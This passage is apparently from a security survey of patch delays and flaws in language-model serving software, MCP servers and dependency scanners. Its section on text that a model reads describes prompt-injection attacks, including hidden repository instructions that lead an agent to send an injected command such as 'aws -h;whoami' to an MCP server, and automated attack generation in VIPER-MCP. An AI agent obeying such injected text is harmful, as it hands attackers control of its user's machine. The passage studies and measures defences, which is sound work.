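Model-serving libraries are easier to trace than skills. vLLM and Ollama, for example, have version numbers, release notes and advisories. Companies and large volunteer communities work on them, so flaws in them, or in the libraries they need, are likely to be fixed. Much of the delay may come afterwards, while other projects adopt the fixed version and operators install it.

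In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used in language-model software. They confirmed only 41 that an attacker has to exploit through a language model, such as one in the part of vLLM that reads a model's requests to call tools. The rest are mostly mistakes familiar from other software, such as failing to check a file path.

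### Old libraries in 52 language-model projects

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the source code of 52 open language models, including StarCoder. These repositories contain code for training or running one model, so they are not serving libraries, but they use many of the same Python packages. The 52 projects import 482 different packages, 94 of which come with Python. Liu and colleagues found 890 known vulnerabilities in them.

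Of the 33 projects with a dependency file, 25 (76%) allowed at least one vulnerable version. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of projects with such a file as 30. StarCoder's file, for example, required exactly version 4.28.1 of transformers, a widely used library for language models, and that version has known flaws. Across all the projects, 18 of the 22 version requirements for transformers allowed a vulnerable release.

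The 76% overstates how many installations would be vulnerable. Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, but an installer normally picks the newest version in the range. For a new installation, loose ranges are more likely to reduce the risk than increase it, because an exact version keeps out later fixes. Liu and colleagues conclude that loose ranges increase the risk, because 28.5% of them were affected, compared with 19.8% of exact versions. An exact version that is safe today may also not stay safe, since in the median package with any known vulnerability, 87.5% of releases had at least one.

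The median flaw was disclosed 56.2 months after the first affected release, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI packages get less scrutiny. But 632 of the 890 flaws are in TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, so the median mostly describes three large projects, and Django and Ansible are general tools for websites and server administration. The time before disclosure is also not part of the vulnerability lifetime.

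Library maintainers had released a fix for 68.9% of the flaws by the time of disclosure. They fixed another 28% a median of 25 days afterwards, and 3.1% remained unfixed. The late fixes may not be typical of maintainers in general, because many of them could come from a single TensorFlow release. By the paper's percentages, about 115 of the roughly 250 late fixes were for low-severity flaws, and that release fixed 117 low-severity flaws.

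The next delay is the patch lag in the language-model projects, the time from a safe version's release to the project's upgrade. Liu and colleagues searched the projects' histories for words such as "security" and "CVE", then read 914 merged pull requests (accepted code changes). Of these, 100 repaired a vulnerability, 79 of them by upgrading a dependency. The median lag was 11 days, the survival curve flattened at around 100 days, and the slowest upgrade took 502 days.

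Eleven days is far quicker than anything in the Chrome store, but the curve includes only upgrades that happened. All 100 pull requests came from nine of the 52 projects, so at least 16 of the 25 projects that allowed vulnerable versions had none and do not appear in the curve. If the projects had ignored as many safe releases as they adopted, the median would be 502 days instead of 11. Popular projects also had many more of these pull requests (the correlation with GitHub stars was 0.97), so the 11 days mainly describe the best-known projects. Some of the others may have upgraded without mentioning security, and the keyword search would have missed those upgrades.

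### Why upgrading a serving stack takes work

A model server has more layers that must be compatible with each other than a browser extension does. On Nvidia hardware, a serving library typically relies on PyTorch for numerical work. PyTorch relies on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics processors, and CUDA needs a recent enough driver.

Liu and colleagues mention a critical flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. An attacker could hide code in a model weights file, and PyTorch would run it even when loading the file in a way that users had thought safe. vLLM operators can't always fix this by installing a newer PyTorch, because vLLM's prebuilt packages contain code compiled for a particular PyTorch release. When they can't, they have to wait for a vLLM release built for the newer PyTorch or recompile vLLM.

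That release may also use a newer version of CUDA, which can require a newer driver. A container image includes PyTorch and most of CUDA but uses the host machine's driver, so rebuilding the image doesn't update the driver. The machine's administrator has to do that, and the change affects every other program that uses the machine's graphics processors.

The operator then has to check that the models still load and give sensible answers, and that the server is still fast enough and has enough memory. A careful test needs the same kind of expensive hardware as the live service. Nobody appears to have measured how much time drivers, models or performance tests add to the patch lag, so they are likely but unproven causes of delay.

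vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix one flaw because the fix would have been "fairly invasive", according to their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025). The flaw let an attacker on the same network run code on a server spread over several machines. It was in vLLM's old engine, V0, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The advisory recommends that anyone running such a server keep it on a secure network.

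The newer engine, V1, does not have the flaw, and the maintainers didn't expect many people to run the affected setup. An operator who still needed V0, perhaps for a model that V1 did not yet support, had to change engines or accept the risk. A list of installed versions would not show which engine a server used.

### Unsafe code copied between serving projects

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces several flaws, including the one in vLLM, to the same few lines of code. Its account begins in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. The parts of a model server often run as separate processes and exchange data through the ZeroMQ messaging library. Llama Stack received these messages with a convenience function that unpacks them using pickle, a Python format for storing objects.

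A pickle message contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them while unpacking the message. Anyone who can send a message to the receiving process can therefore make it run a program. This is acceptable between trusted parts of one machine, but these servers accepted messages from the network without checking who sent them.

The researchers then found nearly the same code in other projects. SGLang, another model-serving library, had a file that began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server had borrowed code from both. The projects responded differently.

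| Project | Date of response | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Left V0 unrepaired and recommended a secure network |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025 | Added a check that each message comes from a sender with the right key |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, another data format |
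| SGLang | No complete fix when Oligo reported | Made partial repairs |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | No fix when Oligo reported | None |

Oligo Security describes the vLLM flaw as fixed because V1 had become the default. The advisory is more precise. An operator who read only Oligo's timeline could wrongly assume that updating was enough to protect a server still using V0.

vLLM and NVIDIA responded seven months after Meta's fix. Each project needed its own fix, as did the five MCP servers that fetched web addresses without checking them. Copied code does not appear in dependency lists, so a dependency scanner could not use Meta's advisory to find the same lines in vLLM. A search for similar code would find these cases more easily than the MCP ones, because the code was copied between projects, whereas the MCP developers mostly made their mistake independently.

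Oligo's researchers also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some apparently from live model servers. They did not establish how many used pickle, so the number with the flaw is unknown.

### SGLang's repeated repairs

SGLang's later history suggests how long a partial repair can leave users exposed. On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported two more places where SGLang unpickled messages from the network. He counted more than 20 places in the code that unpickled data or did something similarly unsafe. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, contacted the maintainers directly on 17 February and wrote a proposed repair in early March. The maintainers had not replied by 11 March.

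CERT/CC published the flaws on 12 March, and version 0.5.10 contained a fix by 7 April, so users waited up to 26 days for it. Attackers could exploit the flaws over the network only if a server had one of two optional features switched on, and an ordinary text server had neither.

On 30 July, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, none of which had a fix, and reported that it had again failed to reach the maintainers. One of the six let an attacker bypass an earlier protection, a filter that was supposed to make pickle safe by refusing a list of dangerous operations. The list was missing at least one operation that an attacker could use.

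At the same time, the maintainers had begun to fix the underlying problem by replacing pickle with MessagePack throughout the code. But pickle was still the default for messages between SGLang's processes, and CERT/CC advised operators to disable it themselves by editing one of the program's files. An active project can evidently leave security reports unanswered, so counts of recent changes are as poor a guide here as they are for MCP servers.

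### Langflow's incomplete fixes

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. Each application is called a "flow", and anyone can run a public flow without logging in. In early 2026, a flaw (CVE-2026-33017) let an attacker put Python code into a request to build a public flow, and the server would run it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit on 25 March and set a deadline of 8 April for repairs, according to *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability*.

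Langflow's release notes and two public databases wrongly listed version 1.8.2 as fixing the flaw. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix among the code changes, so they ran a publicly available attack against version 1.8.2. The attack worked on both the Python package and the official Docker image. The fix was in version 1.9.0, which the maintainers had not yet released.

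On 26 March, attackers were exploiting the flaw and no official release fixed it. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended switching to Langflow's nightly build, an automatically produced test version in which the attack failed. The maintainers quickly corrected the affected versions in GitHub's advisory database. Until then, a scanner that relied on the database would have reported an upgraded server as safe. A survival curve based on the original advisory would have counted servers on 1.8.2 as repaired.

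The same part of Langflow had to be repaired again in July. Its developers had added a check to stop public flows from using components that can run code. IBM (2026), which publishes Langflow's security bulletins, announced on 14 July that the check used an incomplete list that missed several components, including one that analyses spreadsheet data. An attacker could again run code without logging in, although IBM rated the attack as harder to carry out than most. SGLang's filter had failed for the same reason. A list of forbidden items must include every dangerous one, so developers have to remember to extend it whenever they add a component. A list of permitted items is safer, but it blocks harmless additions until somebody approves them.

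IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 21 August describes one of five new flaws in Langflow as "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation". Langflow can offer its flows as MCP tools, and the developers had listed the login settings for which a caller needs a key but left out the default, "none". With an optional MCP component switched on, a caller without a key therefore received the rights of the system's most powerful user. Another of the five came from old versions of the build function, which still worked but lacked a check that the developers had added to the new version.

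| Release | What it was supposed to fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8.2 | Code execution through public flows | The published attack still worked |
| 1.9.0 | The same flaw | Fixed, but the later check missed some components |
| 1.10.2 | The incomplete check | Fixed the missing components |
| 1.11.2 | Five flaws, including the incomplete login repair | Latest of these fixes, August 2026 |

Operators also needed version 1.10.1 to fix another flaw, which IBM had disclosed on 2 July. Following the July and August bulletins meant upgrading three times in about seven weeks, and each upgrade could break an application.

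Field Effect reports that attackers exploited that 2 July flaw too, and that CISA added it to the catalogue on 4 August. Version 1.10.1 already contained the fix, so only servers running 1.10.0 or earlier were still vulnerable. The entry doesn't show how many servers attackers reached, or whether the attacks began before IBM's announcement. Qualys' *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes another catalogue entry, with a deadline of 10 July, for a flaw that let a logged-in user run other people's flows.

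In one of the exploited cases, the longest known delay was in getting a fix from the maintainers. The Stack reports that the security company Tenable told Langflow's maintainers in January about a flaw that let attackers write files anywhere on the server, and that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix it. It was the third Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited in 2026. Adding the two catalogue entries for the other July deadline and the 2 July disclosure brings the number of exploited flaws to at least five. Operators cannot shorten this kind of delay by upgrading promptly, but they can keep the server off the public internet.

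### Counting servers on the open internet

The last step, when an operator installs the fixed version, is the hardest to observe. Researchers can find some model servers, those directly reachable from the internet, with search engines that index connected machines. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a search using one of these, FOFA, in April 2025. It found 320,102 services from 15 kinds of AI software, including 155,423 Ollama servers, 6,077 vLLM servers and 365 running Ray Serve, a library for running models on groups of machines.

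Other counts of Ollama servers are very different. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 10,600 in September 2025, after excluding machines that appeared to run more than 45 services. Real servers rarely run that many, and many of the excluded machines were probably honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. The excluded machines were concentrated at Amazon, which also hosted 88,257 of the services that Hou and colleagues found, so that study's total may include many honeypots.

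Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* compares two Shodan searches for Ollama servers. Cisco's researchers found 1,139 in September 2025, and the same search found over 25,000 in April 2026. The author thinks better indexing explains only part of the increase. But Censys found about nine times as many servers as Cisco did in September 2025, so Shodan must have missed most of them, and the real growth was probably much smaller than twenty-twofold.

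| Source | Date | Ollama servers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 | One search, probably with decoys |
| Cisco, cited by Insecure Stack | September 2025 | 1,139 | One search with limited coverage |
| Censys | September 2025 | About 10,600 | One search, likely decoys removed |
| Insecure Stack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Repeat of Cisco's search |

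These searches count exposed servers but do not show how many lack a security fix. The best available figure for that comes from LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems. Its *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,269 Ollama servers that anyone could use without logging in as of February 2026. About 1,000 of them (8%) ran versions with CVE-2024-37032, a flaw that can let an attacker take over the server through a specially prepared model download. No comparable count by version appears to exist for vLLM, Ray or Langflow.

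### A missing patch and a missing password

None of the 12,269 servers had a password, but only about 1,000 had this flaw. Strangers could still misuse the other 11,000 or so by running models at the owner's expense, deleting them or copying private ones. Updating Ollama does not prevent this because it has no built-in login. A contributor wrote one in 2024, but Ollama's founder declined it and recommended putting a separate program in front of the server to check passwords.

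By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Owners usually expose it by changing one setting to reach it from another machine. LeakIX blames the maintainers for this exposure, arguing that most users will never set up a separate password program. The maintainers prefer to keep Ollama focused on serving models, since organisations handle logins in many different ways. That design is reasonable for a tool on a laptop, but LeakIX's count suggests that many people use Ollama differently.

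Outdated versions and missing passwords make each other worse. A password would not repair an old version, but it would keep most strangers from reaching the flaw. Without one, anyone on the internet can reach any future flaw in Ollama's network functions on the day it is disclosed. Owners can fix the exposure by restoring the default setting or restricting access with a firewall, which takes much less work than upgrading a serving stack and gives them more time to upgrade.

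### What a decay curve would need

Nobody appears to have published how many exposed servers had the 2024 flaw when it was disclosed, so the 1,000 vulnerable servers found in 2026 are not enough to work out how quickly operators repaired it. If there were 2,000 at disclosure, and none of the 1,000 was set up later, half were still vulnerable after well over a year. If there were 20,000, only 5% were. New servers with a fixed version will also have diluted the 8% share.

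A more recent flaw, CVE-2026-7482, would be a better starting point. It became public on 25 February 2026 and affects every Ollama version before 0.17.1 (GCVE, 2026). Most of the servers that LeakIX counted that month probably had it. If LeakIX recorded each server's exact version, rechecking the same servers each week could show what share was still vulnerable.

Scanners already collect data of roughly this kind. In *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelLABS describe mapping exposed Ollama servers with Censys. They made 7.23 million observations of 175,000 servers over 293 days (Arghire, 2026, *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*). That is about 41 observations per server on average, though 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity. Fewer than 175,000 servers were visible on any one day, because the total covers nearly ten months. If the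 scans included version numbers, the researchers could calculate a survival curve from the existing data.

As with remote MCP servers, a network address is not enough to identify a server, because cloud companies reassign addresses when customers leave. An exposed Ollama server shows the names and sizes of its models to anyone who asks, and an unusual collection of models could help the researchers recognise it at a new address. They would also need to exclude honeypots, decoy servers that may imitate an old version indefinitely and make it look as though some owners never upgrade.

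Servers that disappear from the scans need their own category here too. An owner may have put one behind a firewall, which solves the password problem but leaves the old version running where scanners can't reach it. The curve would also cover only servers left open to the internet. Their owners are probably slower to install updates than people who run model servers inside a company network, which outside scans can't measure.

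## Finding vulnerable components and judging which can be exploited

Outside scans can't see the model servers inside a company network, so the people who run them have to find outdated versions themselves. The same goes for MCP servers and skills on a developer's own computer. The usual tool is a dependency scanner, which works in four steps:

1. It reads the project's lock file or its manifest, the file in which the developer declares the libraries the project needs.
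2. It lists every library with its version. Such a list is called a software bill of materials.
3. It looks up each version in databases of advisories.
4. It reports every match.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) examined how much the inventory depends on the file used in the first step. With lock files, two popular inventory programs produced identical lists for every project tested. Manifests worked much less well. The manifest for gym, OpenAI's reinforcement learning library, named 15 libraries, but both programs listed only the five that had an exact version. Both listed 32 after the researchers generated a lock file. A scanner that skips version ranges in this way would leave ReadabiliPy out of the Fetch server's list, because the server accepts any version from 0.2.0 upwards.

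Lock files are often missing, and they can be hard to create afterwards. Zhou and colleagues generated them automatically for 532 of 552 Rust projects but only 42 of 220 Python projects. They tried only one Python tool, and others might do better. A newly generated lock file also shows the versions an installer would choose today, which may differ from those already installed. On the Corelight workstation, where uvx rebuilt the same server with different libraries every few days, only the folder uvx had built would show which versions were running.

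Even a complete lock file lists packages but not the compiled libraries inside them. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identifies 39 packages whose Python code can reach a known vulnerable function in a bundled compiled library. For each, the researchers wrote a short program that used the package normally and confirmed that the vulnerable function ran.

### Servers that a scanner doesn't know about

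A scanner may not find an application's list of MCP servers. In a July 2026 study of 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers, Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% keep the list in a file, but the file's name varies. Among the applications with such a file, 30.7% use the most common name, mcp.json, and 12.8% use mcp_servers.json. A scanner that opened every configuration file with "mcp" in its name would find the list in 69.1% of them, or about 59% of all the applications. Another 14.8% of applications keep the list only in a database, and a few write the servers directly into their code. Scanner makers could add the locations that popular applications use one by one, but they don't need to do this for npm, which has a standard file name, package.json.

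Skills are harder still, since hardly any declare their dependencies in a standard field.

A scanner that finds the servers also needs advisories to compare them with. Majeed and colleagues point out that no vulnerability database is dedicated to MCP servers. General databases list some of their flaws, but coverage is patchy, and developers release some fixes without a CVE number. On 30 September 2026, the developers of Laravel, a PHP framework for building websites, published advisories for two of its AI packages. One package let a chat user make the server fetch internal web addresses. The other, Laravel MCP, could in some configurations let an attacker take over the account of a user who followed a crafted link. Barnes (2026) warned in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that scanners relying on CVE numbers might miss both. Both advisories have GitHub identifiers, so a scanner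 that also reads GitHub's advisories may still find them. The archived servers in the MCPhantom research have neither a CVE number nor a fix.

Finding MCP flaws among the CVE records takes a lot of manual work. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and got 119 records up to February 2026. Eleven were duplicates or had no valid entry. In 72 of the remaining 108, "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging. After further checks they kept 24, of which 11 concerned servers, eight client applications and five development kits.

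Shi and colleagues ran nearly the same search as He and colleagues, also up to February 2026, and found 35 flaws in open-source servers alone, three times as many. The rules He and colleagues used were stricter, but they excluded only 12 records for reasons other than the meaning of "MCP", so they cannot explain the whole gap. If two teams reading the records by hand disagree this much, nobody has a reliable list of published server flaws to scan against.

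The records also lack details that a lifetime study would need. For 20 of the 24 flaws, the sources gave only the year of disclosure. He and colleagues entered these as 1 January, so a lifetime counted from that date could be almost a year too long. The sources did not consistently give affected version ranges or links to fixes either. He and colleagues also contradict themselves about one flaw in the MCP TypeScript kit, writing that it affected releases up to and including 1.25.1 but that 1.25.1 fixed it. They advise readers to install at least 1.25.1, which may still have the flaw.

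### When a flagged library is harmless

Scanners also flag many flaws that attackers cannot exploit, which casts doubt on every prevalence figure for libraries so far. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a library only if the program calls the flawed function and the attacker can supply the input that triggers the flaw. Reachability analysis tries to determine whether a path through the program leads to the flawed function.

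Joplin's clipper, for example, contains a vulnerable copy of Readability.js. But a malicious page may be unable to exploit it, because the test string did no harm in Mozilla's tests when used as a real page title.

Hsu and colleagues likewise write that an extension with a vulnerable library is not necessarily vulnerable itself, because a web page may have no way to trigger the flaw. Some extensions make files available to web pages, which could give an attacker a route, but Hsu and colleagues left counting the exploitable ones to future work. Their 31.5% figure therefore measures how well developers maintain their libraries, and the share of extensions that an attacker could exploit through a library is unknown.

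Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest estimate of the difference. They picked 16 projects at random, four each in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby, from those with fewer than 20 alerts. Two scanners raised 113 alerts. The researchers checked each one by reading the source code and confirmed nine, in four of the projects. In one Ruby project, the scanners flagged ten flaws in activesupport, a large general-purpose library. Nearly all concerned attacks through web requests and were in parts of the library that the project never loaded.

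| Sample | Alerts | Flawed function used or reachable | Confirmed by reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 projects in four languages | 113 | 42 | 9 |
| 12 Go projects | 121 | 31 | Not reported |

Checking which functions the 16 projects used cut the alerts from 113 to 42 and kept all nine confirmed ones. By these counts, the check removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or 68%, although Zhou and colleagues report 61.9%.

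Between one in twelve and one in four alerts therefore mattered in these projects. The samples are small, though, and contain no JavaScript, the language of browser extensions and many MCP servers. The proportion may also vary greatly between libraries. jQuery's best-known flaws are in functions that insert HTML into a page, and many programs that include jQuery probably call them. For an extension with an old version of jQuery, it is usually harder to tell whether a website can supply the HTML than whether the extension calls these functions.

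### Errors in reachability analysis

A reachable flaw can still be harmless. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of the database program MongoDB, which contains a vulnerable copy of the compression library Brotli. MongoDB's code can reach the flawed function, but its default settings never select Brotli.

Automated reachability checks also leave many false alarms. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares scanners with expert judgements, including 30 cases in Go on which the researchers tried two reachability tools. In 70% of these tools' false alarms, experts judged that the program could not reach the vulnerable code, which the tools should have detected. In other languages, advisories often don't name the flawed function in machine-readable form, so a scanner has nothing to search for.

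The opposite mistake, wrongly judging code unreachable, is more dangerous because it can lead people to stop looking. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) checked verdicts of "unreachable" by running two Python programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the analysis tool Joern found no path to 123 of 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 ran during the tests. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. The analysis covered the programs' own functions. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also chose programs on which Joern disagreed with a manually built call graph, so the error rate for Python in general could be much lower.

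Joern missed indirect calls, such as those made by passing a function as a value and calling it later. Four missing connections hid 50 of the 113 functions. MCP servers are probably prone to this problem because their developers typically pass each tool's function to a development kit, which calls it when a model invokes the tool. The server's code may therefore contain no direct call to that function.

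Maintainers can publish their conclusions in a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a particular flaw affects a product. This saves each user from repeating the investigation, but abandoned tools have nobody to write the statement, and Zhou and colleagues note that VEX moves the work to the producer without verifying the producer's conclusion.

### Checking the census of MCP servers

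To measure how often the scanner raised false alarms in the census of registered MCP servers, Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, 42 for each of seven weaknesses. Of the 294 findings, 165 were real, a precision of 0.56. Kraishan also inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing.

| Weakness | Precision | Servers flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
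| Passes on a caller's login token | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Open to the network without a login | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Fetches unchecked web addresses | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Broader permissions than necessary | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The last column multiplies the share of servers flagged by the precision for that weakness. The scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers for command injection, meaning that an attacker's input could run as a command, and seven of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked were real:

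corrected share = (152 / 14,353) × (7 / 42) ≈ 1.06% × 0.167 ≈ 0.18%

That is about 25 servers instead of 152. With only 42 findings, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09% to 0.32%. The scanner was least precise when a finding depended on what the program later does with a value, such as whether text reaches a command line. It had the same difficulty with servers' own code as dependency scanners have with libraries. Its most precise category, unpinned dependencies, is also the least clearly a weakness, because an unpinned dependency can bring in a fix as well as a malicious release.

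The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the weaknesses that the scanner missed. Kraishan found real problems in two of the 120 unflagged files and treats this 1.7% as a small miss rate. But the scanner read 248,817 files, so if the 120 were typical, it would have missed problems in roughly 4,000 files, nearly as many as its 4,719 findings. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but both concerned login tokens, so login-token problems could be much more common than the table suggests.

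### Text that a model reads

An AI agent can expose a flaw in a tool on someone's own computer to an attacker's input. The language model chooses the tool and fills in the values, which it may take from a web page, document or source file that somebody else wrote. Without an agent, the same flaw can look harmless because only the computer's owner gives the tool its input, and the owner can already run any command.

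*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-5277, in an MCP server that runs commands for Amazon's cloud service. The server did not separate commands properly, so the input "aws -h;whoami" ran the harmless help command and then a second command chosen by the attacker. Snyk's researchers showed that an attacker could exploit this flaw through instructions hidden in a repository file that the agent reads. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists similar flaws in an MCP server for Apple's iOS simulator and in one from the software company Kong. These records show that such attacks are possible, but they don't establish that attackers have carried them out.

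In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. They searched the source code of 39,884 open-source server repositories for paths by which a value from the model could reach a command, a file operation or a web request without a proper check. For each path, their program identified the tool an agent would have to call, and a language model wrote requests that might lead the agent to call it with a hostile value. An agent then carried out the requests on a copy of the server that recorded how far the value got, and the program used that record to improve the next request.

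They confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws this way, 67 of which had CVE numbers by publication. One flaw was in bytebot, a computer-operating agent with about 11,000 GitHub stars. An attacker could take full control of bytebot's container with a request to save a file under a specially written name. On Sun and colleagues' test set, two existing MCP scanners raised false alarms in 24.6% and 43.1% of cases and missed between 63.8% and 73.1% of the real flaws.

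The results support, with some reservations, the argument that agents make flaws in local tools reachable. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who controls either the chat prompt or a text that the user asks the agent to process. But the person typing the prompt is often the agent's own user, who is not an attacker, and hidden text in a web page may succeed less often than a direct request. The 106 flaws affect at most 0.27% of the repositories, so exploitable cases of these kinds seem fairly rare, although Sun and colleagues left out flaws that were already known. All 106 were in the servers' own code. An agent could pass hostile text to a flawed library in the same way, but nobody appears to have measured how often that works.

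Attackers often don't need to go through a model to reach servers on the open internet. Of the 414 servers that *Exposed by Design* tested by sending them requests, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard login method for remote MCP servers. Some of these may have had another form of login, but anyone who finds the address of a server with no login can supply the input directly.

### Limiting the harm while a flaw remains

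A user who can't replace a vulnerable tool can still make it harder to exploit. The simplest guard is to have the application ask for approval before each tool call. Majeed and colleagues found that only 37.2% of applications did this, and 20.0% had neither this step nor a list of permitted tools. A prompt helps only if the user notices that a file name or web address looks wrong, and someone who approves dozens of calls a day may not.

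SpellSmith, a method by Shi and colleagues, leaves this judgement to the model. It rewrites tool descriptions and makes the model reconsider each call. The experiments separate the effects of these two parts, and the table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
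| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the identified flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

SpellSmith reduced the share of the 792 malicious prompts that succeeded at least once from 63.89% to 0.13%, or one prompt. Reconsidering accounts for most of its effect.

Shi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which is now old. They report no attacks by someone who knows how SpellSmith works and is trying to get past it. They also don't report how often it blocks legitimate requests, which matters because a guard that refused every call would score 0%. Reconsidering each call takes extra time and computing.

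Written instructions alone can be much weaker. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested attacks that use one malicious MCP server to misuse others connected to the same agent. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the attacks' success rate only from 61.3% to 47.2%. Their own change to the protocol, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement, lowered it to 8.7%. These attacks differ from those on SpellSmith, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a user who only adds a warning to an agent's instructions shouldn't expect SpellSmith's results.

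Isolation works even when the model is fooled. A user can run a server in a container, give it access to a single folder and block connections it doesn't need. Maintainers rarely use isolation as a fix. Only two of the 41 repairs that Shi and colleagues studied relied on it. Isolation also has to leave the tool able to do its job. In the bytebot case, the container would confine an attacker who had no other flaw to exploit, but the attacker could still reach everything the user had given the agent inside it.

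## Store deadlines, removals and legal duties

The owner of a store can act on every copy of the software it has distributed, whereas containers and approval prompts protect one user at a time. Google did this when it moved the Chrome Web Store from Manifest V2 to Manifest V3, two versions of the extension format, which sets what a package may contain and which browser functions it may use. The change was not aimed at old libraries, but developers had to publish a new release to comply. The transition is therefore the best available test of whether a store can make inactive developers update their extensions.

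### Deadlines that kept moving

Google proposed Manifest V3 at the end of 2018 and released it in November 2020. From January 2022, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the store refused new public V2 extensions but let existing ones stay for the time being. Google first planned to end V2 in January 2023, then planned to remove the remaining V2 extensions in January 2024, and then postponed that removal too.

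Developers mostly ignored the V3 announcements. Hsu and colleagues found that developers updated between 200 and 600 extensions on an average day, with no spike after any of the main announcements. The share of the store's extensions still using V2 fell from 74% in February 2023 to 62% in July 2023.

Even the 26% share of extensions on V3 in February 2023 is weak evidence of migration, because every new public extension had to use V3 by then. Developers added about 2,700 extensions a month, or some 35,000 in the thirteen months after the rule began. Given how quickly new extensions leave the store, roughly 26,000 of these would have remained. About 32,000 extensions used V3, so the migration of only around 6,000 older ones, 5% of the store, would account for the rest. This fits the finding in *Work-in-Progress* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) that fewer than 5% of extensions had moved to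 V3 before Google paused the transition. More than 3,100 extensions also went back to V2 after moving to V3.

Updates jumped once, on 19 and 20 April 2022, when developers updated over 900 extensions a day. News outlets reported on the 19th that the store was introducing badges, including a Featured badge for extensions that follow Google's recommended practices, and Google announced them the next day. Hsu and colleagues assume that developers were trying to qualify for them. The timing fits, but nobody seems to have asked the developers. If the badges caused the whole increase, they led to between 600 and 1,400 extra updates over the two days, in at most about 1% of the store's extensions.

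### The deadline that Google kept

In November 2023 Google published a new schedule, and this time the phase-out began when planned.

| Date | What Google did | V2 extensions already installed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Began warning users of Chrome's test versions and took the Featured badge from V2 extensions | Still worked |
| October 2024 | Began switching V2 extensions off in ordinary Chrome | Users could switch them back on |
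| March 2025 | Switched them off by default for everyone | Users could still switch them back on |
| July 2025 | Removed that option and soon afterwards the exemption for companies | Stopped working in current versions of Chrome |
| August 2026 | Removed all remaining V2 extensions from the store | Received no more updates |

*Developers Insight On Manifest v3 Privacy and Security Webextensions* (Polčák, Maone and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,110 Chrome extensions found by searching the store for "privacy" and "security". The move to V3 sped up about three months before the deadline. By 26 August 2024, 756 extensions used V3, 266 still used V2 and 88 had left the store. Of the 50 with more than a million users, 44 had moved to V3. V3 and V2 extensions left the store at similar rates (8% and 7%), so the old format was not the main reason for leaving.

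Some of the acceleration probably happened because developers believed the deadline. But Google had also filled gaps in V3 during 2023, which allowed some developers to move who couldn't before. The share on V3 also includes extensions written for it from the start. Privacy and security extensions may have found the move harder than the rest of the store did, because V3 removed the function that many ad blockers used to inspect and stop web requests.

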